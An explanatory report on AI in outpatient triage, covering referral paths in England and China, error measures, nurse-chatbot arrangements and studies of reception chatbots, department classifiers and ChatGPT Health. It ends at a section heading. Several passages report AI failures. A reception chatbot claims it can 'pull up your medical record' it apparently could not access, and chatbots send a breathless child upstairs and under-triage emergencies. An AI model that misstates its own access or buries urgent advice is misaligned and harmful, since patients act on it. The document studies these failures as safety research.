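# AI and human staff in outpatient triage: patient safety when software directs hospital patient flow

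## How does a patient reach the right clinic, and where does AI come in?

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and who should provide it. It is best known from emergency departments, but hospitals also triage outpatients, who come for a consultation, test or treatment without being admitted. Nurses, clerks, general practitioners (GPs) and specialists have traditionally done this work. Many hospitals now use software for part of it, which may ask patients about their symptoms, suggest a department, estimate urgency or fill appointment slots. This is hybrid triage, in which software and staff each do part of the work for the same patients. Many of the newer tools use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation and write answers, reports or classifications.

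Hospitals want the help because they handle so many patients. England had 150.3 million outpatient appointments in the year to March 2026, and patients did not attend 8.2 million of them, according to NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2025-26* (2026). At the end of June 2026, 7.3 million referrals, belonging to about 6.2 million people, were waiting for treatment. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026) reports that 65.8% had waited 18 weeks or less, against a standard of 92%. That is 4.3 percentage points better than a year earlier, but GPs keep referring more patients. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reports a projection by the Health Foundation, a think tank, that on recent trends it will take 35 weeks to treat 92% of patients in 2029. In China, hospitals and smaller clinics together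 recorded 10.65 billion patient visits in 2025, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026).

### Two ways in

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman has had headaches for two weeks and never had them before. Her scalp hurts when she combs her hair. Most new headaches are harmless, but hers might be caused by giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. If so, she needs blood tests and steroids at once, usually under a rheumatologist. She doesn't know that her headaches could be urgent or which specialist she might need.

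A patient in England starts with her GP. NHS Dorset, a local health body, tells patients who want to be seen at a hospital or clinic to speak to their GP first, and patients in the Netherlands also normally need to go through a GP to see a specialist. The GP takes a history, examines her and decides whether she needs a hospital at all. Software may already have collected her symptoms through an online form. If the GP is unsure, an NHS scheme pays the practice £20 each time it asks a specialist for advice before referring. According to NHS England's *NHS delivers record numbers of treatments as waiting list drops* (2025), the scheme kept over a million patients off the waiting list between July 2024 and March 2025.

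Suppose the GP does refer her. *Referring a patient*, the NHS guide to the national referral software, sets out a fixed order of steps. The GP first sets the priority as routine, urgent or "two-week wait", which is used mainly for suspected cancer, then selects the specialty and the clinic type within it. The software lists matching services, and the patient chooses among them before anyone picks a date and time. According to the NHS's *Referrer best practice guidelines*, the practice should book urgent and two-week-wait referrals on the spot, while other patients can book later online, in an app or by telephone.

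In some hospital services, a specialist checks the GP's referral before the patient is given an appointment. The specialist decides whether to see the patient, advise the GP or send the patient to a different clinic, and hospital staff then agree a date with the patient, as the NHS's *Supporting clinical referral pathways* describes. AI fits naturally at this step because the referral is a letter, which software can read to suggest a clinic or an urgency to the specialist, who makes the decision.

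The English path can also fail without any wrong medical judgement. The hospital cannot view or act on a referral until the practice attaches the letter. The practice has three days to do that for a routine case and one day for an urgent one before the software marks it overdue. If the hospital rejects the referral, it goes back to a worklist at the practice, where staff have to notice it and find another service. The NHS guide tells practices to monitor all these lists regularly. A patient whose referral is on one of them may well believe she is in the queue.

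In much of China, the same woman can skip the GP and choose a department herself, using a hospital's app or going to the registration desk. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, specialists see patients who have no referral, and patients wait a long time for fragmented care. Chinese hospitals had 4.26 billion visits in 2023, and only 59.2% of public hospitals offered an appointment system. Even so, primary-level facilities took 52.6% of all visits in 2025, a figure that CGTN (2026) attributes to the head of the health commission.

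At the registration desk, a nurse may direct a patient to a department, though Tao and colleagues note that nurses in this role often lack the training for a full assessment. A chatbot can now give these directions too. Tencent Cloud's *Product Introduction* describes one that matches a patient's complaint to a department or doctor during online registration. The National Health Commission has encouraged such tools since November 2024, when it issued *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, a reference list of AI uses in health care. The list is still current policy, and the Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）* is a regional plan for putting it into practice. The list is a good guide to where software can be used during a visit, but it doesn't show how many hospitals have adopted these uses.

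### From the waiting room to follow-up

Once she has a slot, the two systems look more alike. In the waiting room, staff check her in, call her when her turn comes and keep some watch for patients who look unwell. The National Health Commission list includes software for the first two jobs, which directs her through the building, tells her when her turn arrives and reminds her about payment and tests, but it includes none for spotting patients who look unwell. A nurse may see that she has started bumping into chairs, but a queue app won't detect the change unless she types something into it.

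While she waits, she may also answer a chatbot's questions about her symptoms, past illnesses and earlier test results. The software turns her answers into a draft history that the doctor can read before seeing her. The doctor then questions and examines her, makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment, and an LLM can draft the record. The draft history is useful if it is right. If she didn't mention her scalp and the chatbot didn't ask about it, the doctor starts with a neat history that lacks the important fact.

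Patients then have tests. Staff take blood and run scanners, a doctor interprets the results, and image-analysis software can mark suspicious areas on a scan. Tests can also come before the consultation. NHS England (2026) lists sending patients "straight to test" as one way to cut unnecessary appointments. Whoever reads the referral must then choose the right test without having met the patient, so the first sorting matters more.

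Follow-up is the last step. Clinic staff pass on results, arrange another visit or refer the patient back to her GP. Automated telephone calls and chatbots can ask how she is recovering and whether her drugs are causing side effects, and can answer common questions. Someone still has to read her replies, because a report of blurred sight, for example, is much more useful if it reaches a doctor that afternoon.

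### Which department, how soon, which slot

People use "triage" for three different decisions. Routing is the choice of department, clinic or service, and misrouting is choosing the wrong one. Urgency is how soon the patient needs to be seen. The slot is the date and time of the appointment. The English referral screens have a separate field or step for each, but everyday speech and product names don't distinguish them. For example, the Chinese list has an entry whose title translates as "intelligent outpatient triage", and its text covers recommending a department and a doctor but doesn't mention rating urgency. A hospital that wants to pick out its sickest patients would need a different tool.

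The decisions about the woman with the headache can go wrong independently. If she goes to neurology today, she is arguably in the wrong department, but a neurologist will probably recognise the arteritis and start treatment. Rheumatology is the right department, but if she is booked there as a routine case, she may be blind before the appointment. Even if the department and the urgency are both right, rheumatology may have no free slot this week, and a clerk or a booking program may put her in the first gap that appears. Software that predicts no-shows helps only with this last decision, and although it can free up a slot, it doesn't identify which patient needs it most.

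Routing, which looks the easiest of the three, is harder than it seems because hospitals divide their departments differently. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Medical Triage under Uncertainty* that one hospital may file a headache under internal medicine and another under neurology. Large hospitals also have narrow departments, such as pancreatic surgery or vascular surgery, that small ones lack. The patient records they collected in China span 9 main departments and 62 sub-departments. The right department therefore depends on the hospital as well as the patient, and a tool tuned to one hospital can recommend a clinic that another doesn't have.

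A routing error also has different consequences in the two systems. In China, a patient who picks the wrong department will often find out the same day, when the doctor tells her. She loses her registration and some hours in a queue, and she may have to pay again. The average outpatient visit cost 357.7 yuan in 2025, about $53. No one medically trained looks at her case before she sees that doctor, so if a chatbot chose the department, its questions may be the only assessment she gets until then.

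In England, a GP has examined the patient and a hospital specialist may have read the referral letter, so there are more chances to catch the mistake. But a mistake they miss can delay care by weeks because queues are long, and waits vary by specialty. According to NHS England, 70.7% of those waiting for rheumatology at the end of June 2026 had waited 18 weeks or less, compared with 61.8% for neurology and 59.0% for ear, nose and throat. A patient may wait months before learning that she is in the wrong queue. The effects of such delays on patients are discussed later.

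### How to count the mistakes

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is, and over-triage means rating her as more urgent. Under-triage can injure the patient, while over-triage mostly hurts other people by using up early appointments and staff attention they needed.

Suppose a hospital runs software over 1,000 new outpatients, of whom 50 are truly urgent. The numbers are invented.

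| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags as urgent | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Software does not flag | 20 | 912 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software has under-triaged 20 patients and over-triaged 38. Four measures describe its performance:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the software flags: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it correctly leaves unflagged: 912 of 950, or 96%.
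- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent: 30 of 68, or 44%.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all patients whom it puts in the correct group: 942 of 1,000, or 94.2%.

The software missed two in every five urgent patients despite an accuracy of 94.2%. Accuracy mostly reflects how well it classified non-urgent patients, because they make up 95% of the total. A program that never flagged anybody would miss all 50 urgent patients but still be 95% accurate, because it would be right about the other 950. Its accuracy would be higher than that of the software in the table, even though it would be useless for triage.

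Hospitals can usually adjust how readily such software flags a case. If this hospital lowers the threshold, the software might catch 45 of the 50 urgent patients but also flag 190 who are not urgent. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, while accuracy would drop to 80.5% and positive predictive value to 19%. Staff would have 235 flagged cases to review instead of 68, or about 11 extra reviews for each extra urgent patient found. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long a review takes and what happens to the patients the software misses. Accuracy can't settle the question, because it falls here even though the software misses fewer urgent patients.

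Positive predictive value also depends on how common urgent cases are. If the original software, with its sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 96%, were used in an emergency department where 300 of every 1,000 patients are urgent, it would flag 180 of them and 28 non-urgent patients, so 87% of its flags would be correct. In a quiet clinic where only 10 in 1,000 are urgent, about 13% of the same software's flags would be correct. A nurse there would see roughly seven false alarms for every real one, and might reasonably start to ignore the flags.

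Triage scales often have more than two levels (the English referral screen has three), so researchers have to decide how to count a patient placed one level too low, and whether two levels too low is worse. For routing, the table needs a row and a column for every department, and an average across all departments can hide poor results in a small one. A tool might correctly route most of the thousands of patients who need general internal medicine and still misroute most of the few who need rheumatology.

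## How is the work divided between the AI and the staff?

The imaginary software in the earlier table missed 20 of 50 urgent patients. A nurse who speaks to every patient may notice some of those 20, but a nurse who sees only the 68 flagged cases will not see any of them. Hospitals mostly divide the work in one of five ways, and each can let through a different kind of mistake.

| Arrangement | Who gets the patient's words first | Mistake that can pass without anyone seeing it |
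|---|---|---|
| AI answers, and a nurse steps in on an alert | The chatbot | A wrong answer that sets off no alert |
| AI takes the history, and a doctor reads the report | The chatbot | A symptom that the chatbot never asks about or leaves out |
| AI filters calls or messages, and passes some to nurses | The voice agent or sorting program | An urgent request that the software deals with itself |
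| AI flags urgent cases, and a clinician confirms them | The software | An urgent case without a flag |
| AI advises a nurse, who decides | The nurse | A danger sign that the software doesn't prompt her to ask about |

### Calls, messages and histories

Filtering calls can divert many patients from nurses. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot of a telephone agent in North Carolina cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. The Espinosa Neuroscience Institute, an outpatient neurology practice, put a voice assistant on its telephones in March 2026. According to the practice's own evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice*, such assistants can answer several calls at once, collect patients' details, give standard replies, book appointments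 and route requests. If a caller asks to move an appointment and mentions in passing that her left hand has gone weak, the assistant may give her a new date without any nurse learning about the weakness.

DIHI (2026), an innovation group at Duke's health system, has built an LLM system that sorts patient messages by purpose into categories that triage nurses helped define. If the system chooses the wrong category, the message may be among the last that staff open.

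A voice agent can also miss information that a nurse would hear. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) examines real follow-up calls by a clinical voice agent that worked from a transcript of what patients said. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words. Software that looked for frustration in the transcript alone missed it in many of these short replies because only the patient's tone expressed it. Researchers usually test such software on recordings of actors, where the problem is much less visible because short replies are rarer. In one standard collection, only 13% of utterances are that short. A transcript could presumably also omit signs of medical symptoms, such as breathlessness or confusion.

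A hospital can have a nurse check every call instead. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a voice system that made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients due to have procedures. The system gave them approved instructions, recorded their answers and passed on worrying ones, but it could not give advice about medication. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call, though a nurse who reads a transcript can't hear how the patient sounded.

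When a chatbot takes the history, a doctor will eventually see the patient, so the risks come from the wait and from what the report omits. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, specialists read the chatbot's report for about 15 seconds before the consultation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which took place in a primary care clinic, a physician supervised each chat live. If a patient types that she has chest pain, a live supervisor can act at once, while a specialist might not open the report until an hour later.

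Noora Health, a non-profit, supports a programme that trains the families of mothers and newborns in district hospitals across nine Indian states, and its software flags emergencies among the families' messages. Its developers first asked an LLM to judge each message directly, but found its mistakes hard to trace. They then limited the LLM to picking out symptoms and wrote fixed rules to decide what counts as an emergency. The new version has handled 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7% of them, according to *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026). It wrongly escalated cases at a rate of 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies. The programme can count both kinds of error because nurses see which messages are flagged and can override wrong predictions. Staff who opened only flagged messages would soon notice the false alarms but might never learn that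 the software had missed an emergency.

Some proposals have people review only certain messages. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) suggests that people should check every message that a model labels urgent and every message on which several models disagree. Where the models agree that a patient can look after herself, a future system might accept the answer and audit a sample of these cases. This is sensible, but models can agree on a wrong answer, and the audit would then be the only chance to catch it.

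Even when a nurse makes the decision, which seems safest because she hears the patient herself, she may depend on the software for her questions. El Arab and colleagues describe a study of patients with dizziness and balance problems in which nurses read out questions that an AI had written, then typed in standardised versions of the answers. Nobody independently checked how faithful those versions were to what the patients said. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the specialist's for 140 of the 176 patients in the analysis, and its misses included conditions that needed prompt treatment.

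Telephone nurses already follow written guidelines, and *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM follows the same ones. The system chooses a guideline from a brief intake note and works through its questions, and the first "yes" determines whether the caller needs an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment or care at home. A nurse could see which question produced the advice, which is an advantage over a model that gives only an answer. But the system can use only what is in the note, so it would miss a caller's slurred speech if the person who took the call didn't write it down.

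### A chatbot at the reception desk

The most detailed evidence on a chatbot that answers patients itself, with a nurse's support, comes from an early randomised trial in Chinese outpatient reception (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*). The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so its error rates are a poor guide to a current model's. The way the researchers organised the work is still instructive.

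Researchers first recorded 35,418 conversations between patients and nurses at ten reception desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. About 43% were administrative, 33% were about triage and 21% were about basic medical matters, such as how to take aspirin. A receptionist can't tell in advance which kind the next conversation will be. One patient, among others asking for the water dispenser or a face mask, said that the back of their head had hurt the night before, that they had sweated heavily, and that the pain was now gone.

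The researchers compiled local facts from the conversations: where each department is, when it opens, which machine prints invoices, and which patients must go to the fever clinic. The chatbot received these facts along with each question. *From general to specific* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by members of the same team, reports that the researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a random 2% of the recorded dialogues.

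Before the trial, Wan and colleagues tested several versions of the chatbot on recorded questions. Raters scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Version | Factual accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full chatbot | 4.18 | 4.13 |
| Without fine-tuning | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| Hospital handbook in place of facts from conversations | 2.74 | 3.62 |
| Without local facts | 1.98 | 3.16 |
| Ordinary GPT-3.5 | 1.43 | 2.21 |

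Fine-tuning hardly affected these two scores, but local facts made a large difference. On triage questions alone, removing them cut the factual score from 4.29 to 2.02 and the safety score from 3.90 to 3.35. Without them, the chatbot told one patient that invoices were available only at a window, when a machine also printed them, and directed another to two possible places for a blood test, only one of which was right. The handbook was a weak substitute, perhaps because much of it covered matters such as cleaning and the size of the cardiology team. This finding probably applies to newer models too. Even if a better model has far more medical knowledge, it can't reliably tell patients which floor the laboratory is on unless somebody supplies that information and keeps it up to date.

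The protocol lists one hospital in Shenzhen as the trial site. Patients in the chatbot group spoke into a microphone, software turned their speech into text, and the chatbot replied aloud. A nurse reviewed and corrected the reply only if the system raised an alert. Patients in the other group spoke to a nurse face to face. The analysis covers 2,164 participants, 1,080 with the chatbot and 1,084 with nurses alone.

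Patients in the chatbot group rated their satisfaction 3.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.39 for those helped by nurses alone. Questions and answers were repeated in only 3.2% of the chatbot group's conversations, compared with 14.4% for nurses alone, and negative emotion appeared in 2.4%, compared with 7.8%. Curt replies from overworked nurses may explain these differences. In the transcripts, patients who were told "it's written here" often had to ask again. Raters found the answers in the chatbot group fuller and kinder on average.

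There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Patients knew whether they were talking to a chatbot. Twenty nurses switched between the two groups every four hours, and El Arab and colleagues note that the analysis apparently did not adjust for differences between nurses or shifts. The protocol also limited the trial to people aged 20 to 60, which excludes many of a hospital's patients, such as the 62-year-old woman with the headache.

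The two groups had nearly equal safety scores, averaging 4.03 with the chatbot and 4.00 with nurses alone. For triage questions, the averages were 3.85 with the chatbot and 3.92 without, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers scored answers but didn't follow people afterwards to see whether anyone came to harm, and an average near 4 can include a few answers that score 1, so these results don't show that the two arrangements were equally safe for patients.

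### The wheezing child

One answer that scored 1 was about a child who coughed often, had started to wheeze and had just complained of difficulty breathing. The parent asked whether a doctor could see the child immediately. The nurse suspected asthma, sent them straight to the emergency department on the same floor and said she would tell the staff there to expect them.

The chatbot suspected asthma too. It directed them to paediatrics on the third floor, by lift or stairs, and suggested asking at the reception desk there if they were unsure. It added only afterwards that difficulty breathing is a serious symptom that may need emergency treatment, and that they could "also" go to the emergency department.

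Wan and colleagues don't say which phase of the study this exchange comes from. They print a nurse's answer and a chatbot's answer to the same question, which fits the testing on recorded conversations before the trial, because each patient in the trial was in only one group. The family therefore probably received the nurse's answer and not the chatbot's.

The chatbot had the medical knowledge it needed, since it named the likely disease and recognised a serious symptom. It also had the relevant local rules, that children under 14 go to paediatrics and that emergencies go to the emergency department. It seems to have applied both and put the paediatrics rule first. Complete answers also scored well in this study, where the chatbot group averaged 4.37 for completeness and nurses alone averaged 3.42. But a frightened parent who hears a long answer read aloud may set off for paediatrics before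 hearing about the emergency department.

The safety scale doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from much smaller ones. Raters also gave a 1 to an answer about parking fees because it could have cost the patient money. A hospital that wanted to know how often its chatbot endangered someone's life would need to count those cases separately.

Newer collections of errors show the same pattern. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reported occasional chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, then listed warning signs and advised emergency care if any of them occurred. Clinicians judged this a triage mistake because the model treated urgent care as secondary and left the patient to decide whether it applied. The case is less clear-cut than the child's, since the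 tightness came and went, but it suggests that a model can list warning signs and still fail to base its advice on them.

### What sets off the alert

In the Shenzhen trial, a nurse stepped in only when an alert signalled that the chatbot might be unsure of its answer. Wan and colleagues list phrases that recur when the chatbot is unsure, including "I'm not sure", "I cannot answer", "I'm a language model" and a recommendation to visit the hospital. If an answer resembled these phrases, a nurse checked it before the patient heard it.

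Among the 1,080 chatbot answers in the trial, the researchers later identified 40 that were uncertain or potentially harmful. The alert caught 34 of them and missed 6, which gives the published sensitivity of 85.0%. It went off 36 times in all, including 2 false alarms, which gives the published positive predictive value of 94.4%. Both percentages measure how well the alert detected problem answers, not urgent patients.

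Nurses therefore had to check about 3% of the answers. Erping Long, who led the research, told Yale Scientific's *Introducing Your New Receptionist* that the technology can handle 95% of responses completely. Two false alarms are unlikely to make staff ignore the alerts. The six misses are harder to judge because there were only 40 bad answers, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 94%. Six misses in 1,080 answers is one in 180. Receptionist nurses in China deal with nearly one case a minute, so at a busy desk this chatbot would let through a bad answer about every three hours. Some of these would be trivial, but staff would not know which, because an answer without an alert goes straight to the patient.

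An alert that looks for hedging phrases works well when the chatbot hedges, but it can't catch errors stated with confidence, which patients are most likely to believe. When one patient asked for a vaccination, the chatbot replied that it was an AI language model and not an actual hospital. That phrase is on the alert's list, so a nurse would have stepped in and explained that community hospitals give vaccinations. But the answer about the wheezing child contains no listed phrase, and neither does an answer that sent a patient down a corridor to Building 1 when, as the nurse pointed out, the patient was already there.

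Sun and colleagues describe a more elaborate alert, in which phrase matching is the first of three checks. In the second, GPT-4 assesses whether the answer is helpful, logical and safe, and the third compares the answer with the stored local facts. In principle, these two checks could catch confident errors. The third should catch a wrong building, and the second might flag an answer that sends a breathless child upstairs. Sun and colleagues give the same 85.0% sensitivity for this version, so if all three checks were running in the trial, six bad answers got past all of them. The 40 bad answers also included uncertain ones, which are the easiest to detect. Sensitivity for confident and dangerous answers could therefore be well below 85%, and the trial had too few of them to measure it.

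A chatbot's confident errors can look like good service. A patient due for a gastroscopy the next day asked whether they could eat and drink. The nurse asked to see the patient's records and prescription before answering. The chatbot offered to "pull up your medical record" and said that, according to the doctor's instructions, the patient should stop eating and drinking after midnight. Wan and colleagues present this as an example of greater efficiency. But according to Sun and colleagues, the chatbot received only its role, the patient's question and the local facts, so it probably had no medical record to pull up. Its advice matched the nurse's, but a doctor might have given a patient with diabetes different instructions.

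### Connecting a chatbot to hospital records

A chatbot that can open a patient's record wouldn't need to invent one. *PIORS* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this connection could work in a prototype reception system, where one AI talks to the patient and another deals with the hospital's computers.

The first AI acts as the nurse. It asks why the patient has come, recommends a department and collects a history. At each point it also decides whether it needs outside information, such as a doctor's schedule or the notes from an earlier visit, and if so requests it in ordinary language. The second AI, the assistant, turns that request into a command the hospital information system can carry out and returns the result. The first AI can then ask a returning patient how her symptoms have changed since her last visit, instead of starting over.

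When the conversation ends, the nurse AI summarises it and prompts the assistant to create a medical record. The record holds the patient's details, main complaint, recommended department, past illnesses and drug allergies. The doctor receives it before the consultation. The assistant can read schedules but can't yet book appointments. Bao and colleagues list booking, payment and examination planning as possible extensions.

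Nobody has tried PIORS in a working clinic. The researchers tested it on simulated patients, played by an LLM using 500 real outpatient records. It recommended the same department as the human doctors in 82.2% of cases, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with ordinary instructions. Even PIORS sent more than one in six simulated patients to the wrong department. The test may also have been easier than real reception work. After removing poor-quality records, the researchers kept only 36 of the hospital's 174 departments, and those they dropped may include the narrow specialties that are easiest to confuse.

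Access to records would remove one source of invented answers, but it also makes mistakes last longer. If the Shenzhen chatbot gave a wrong answer, one patient heard it once. The PIORS assistant can create, change and delete records, and its design includes no step for staff to approve an entry before the assistant saves it. If a patient says that penicillin once gave her a rash and the summary leaves it out, the doctor who sees her that morning may ask about allergies again, but a doctor who reads the record a year later may assume that someone already asked.

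## How accurately does AI choose the department and the urgency?

How much staff need to check the software's choices depends on how often it is wrong. Researchers have mostly measured this on written cases, which are easier to assess than worried patients. On those cases, software chooses departments fairly well. Its results on urgency are less consistent, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the way it was tested.

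### Learning departments from old records

The older way to choose a department uses a text classifier, a program that sorts text into fixed categories. Developers train it on thousands of past records, each pairing a description of symptoms with the department that saw the patient. Whenever the program's choice differs from the record, the training procedure slightly changes the numerical weights that connect words with departments. After enough records, chest pain on climbing stairs will count heavily towards cardiology. The program learns to predict where patients went, which isn't always where they should have gone. If a hospital's patients with sore scalps have usually ended up in dermatology, the classifier may well send the woman with the headache there too.

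*Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier at Shanghai's Xinhua Hospital, which has 79 outpatient departments and treats many children. The researchers kept 395,790 records from about 1.18 million visits in 2021, dropping check-ups, eye tests, repeat prescriptions and a large group of records from which they couldn't extract any symptoms. The system uses BERT, an older kind of language model that can classify text but can't hold a conversation. It picks out symptoms and body parts from the patient's description and translates them into standard medical terms, so that "I feel pain in my head" and "headache" count as the same symptom. It combines these terms with the patient's age and sex to rank the departments.

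Doctors' notes are imperfect training data for this job because they are more thorough than patients' own descriptions. The median record listed four symptoms, while the median patient mentioned one. Yang and colleagues therefore deleted symptoms from the records at random to make them more like what patients say. They report an accuracy of 89.45% on 3,957 thinned-out records kept back for testing, counting a case as correct if the right department was among the top three suggestions. The first suggestion was right 75.8% of the time. The system also extracted symptoms less accurately from everyday language. In medical records, 84% of the symptoms it extracted were correct, compared with 61% in online conversations between patients and doctors.

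### Xinhua's system against its nurses

In early 2023, the researchers compared the system with experienced triage nurses on 306 patients. The nurses spoke to the patients, and staff entered the symptoms into the system. General physicians then judged both sets of recommendations without knowing which was which.

| Measure | What it counts | Nurses | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Patients whose first recommended department was a precise fit | 92.13% | 90.49% |
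| Accuracy | Recommended departments that were correct | 98.03% | 91.53% |
| Recall among the top three | Suitable departments that appeared in the top three suggestions | 52.66% | 62.30% |
| Time | Average length of the consultation | 14.33 seconds | 10.11 seconds |

"Accuracy" has an unusual meaning here. A nurse who names only one department scores 100% if it is suitable, but if two others were also suitable, her recall is only a third. This is how the nurses could score 98% for accuracy and 53% for recall.

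The two accuracies can't be compared directly either. The nurses named main departments, such as paediatrics or cardiology, while the system chose among many more subspecialties, such as the paediatric fever clinic. The physicians who judged the answers named only main departments, so the researchers accepted any subspecialty within the right department. If a child needs a paediatric heart clinic, a nurse who says "paediatrics" is marked correct, though the parents still have to choose among 19 paediatric departments. A system that says "paediatric fever" is also marked correct, even though it sends the family to the wrong clinic.

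The comparison was unfair to the system in one way, as Yang and colleagues argue, but the marking also did not penalize the mistakes that a subspecialty tool is most likely to make. The system found the right part of the hospital 91.53% of the time. The test on old records is probably a better guide to how often it finds the right clinic, and in that test its first suggestion was wrong about one time in four.

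The researchers also left many difficult cases out of the comparison. Of the 787 people who came to the desk, they excluded those who had no specific symptoms, had trouble speaking, were in an abnormal mental state or were so unstable that they needed immediate help.

The hospital made the system available on patients' phones on 27 October 2022. Between 29 October and 5 December, patients cancelled 3.53% of 434,200 registrations, compared with 3.83% of 418,714 in the same weeks of 2021. The drop is too large to be chance, but some other change between the two years probably caused it. At the 2021 rate, patients would have cancelled about 1,300 more registrations. Only 3,590 people used the system to find a department in January 2023. If use was similar in November, the system would have had to prevent a cancellation by roughly one user in three to explain the drop, but patients cancelled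 fewer than one registration in 25 before the system was introduced.

### Letting the model ask

An LLM can recommend a department without being trained on the hospital's own records, but it needs a list of the departments. It bases each reply on its instructions and the conversation so far, and it can reply with a question. If a patient types only "headache", it can ask about her sight or her scalp, which the Xinhua classifier could not do, and then take her answer into account. However, it may ask the wrong question or stop asking too soon.

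The early evidence is thin. In *Assessing the utility of artificial intelligence throughout the triage outpatients* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 45 outpatients in China filled in a form with their age, gender and symptoms, which was given to both triage staff and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Five doctors compared the recommendations. Three found them consistent for every patient, and the other two for 95.6% and 93.3%. Every patient received both kinds of triage, although the title describes a randomised controlled study. Agreement with staff also doesn't prove that either was right, and even perfect agreement across 45 patients would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of one in 15.

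*Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger test, using 264 cases that physicians adapted from published Chinese case reports across 33 departments. GPT-4o processed each case three times and recommended an acceptable department in 92.63% of the 792 runs. It did slightly better in internal medicine (93.51%) than in general surgery (91.46%). The PIORS prototype described earlier did worse on simulated patients, but the tests differ too much to rank the two systems. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o did not have to question patients, because a physician had already chosen the facts in each description.

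In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, scored 100% on "triage" of 1,854 simulated patients. This score means less than it seems to, because the task was to add up points for blood pressure, pulse, breathing, temperature and alertness from a published table. Doing this correctly is useful, but it is mostly simple arithmetic, and outpatients typing at home rarely know their blood pressure.

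Newer models are still poor at a separate skill, knowing when to ask for more information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical conversations rebuilt in stages. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. The researchers told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right response was to ask, the models did so in only 33.5% of their answers, and they often recommended care before they had the facts to choose it.

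In one of their examples, a user writes only that they feel dizzy. ChatGPT told them to lie down, listed many symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance and some harmless causes, and put its questions at the end. Because the answer does ask questions, one could fairly object to the scoring, which depends on another model, GPT-5.5, deciding which single action each answer conveyed. But somebody who is actually dizzy may not read as far as the questions. A hospital can partly solve this in its own software by withholding the recommendation until the patient has answered certain questions.

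### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice service for consumers, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it the same month and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the service. The researchers used 60 short written cases, which covered 30 scenarios with and without test results. They presented each case under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the recommendation. According to the study's log, the service was running on GPT-5 mini.

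For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Among cases with a single correct answer, it was most accurate on the two middle options, choosing correctly for 93% of patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of those who needed one within two days. But it told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and it under-triaged 52% of the emergencies.

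The 52% under-triage figure, which has attracted the most attention, comes from only 64 answers about four vignettes covering two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a further 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta, it missed no emergencies. The service recognised the dramatic emergencies but underrated two that get worse over hours, so the 52% does not mean that it misses half of all emergencies.

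The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in one version a blood test showed carbon dioxide building up, a sign that breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one ketoacidosis case it identified the disease correctly but gave the same recommendation. The reception chatbot made a similar mistake with the wheezing child.

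### How much of the failure came from the format?

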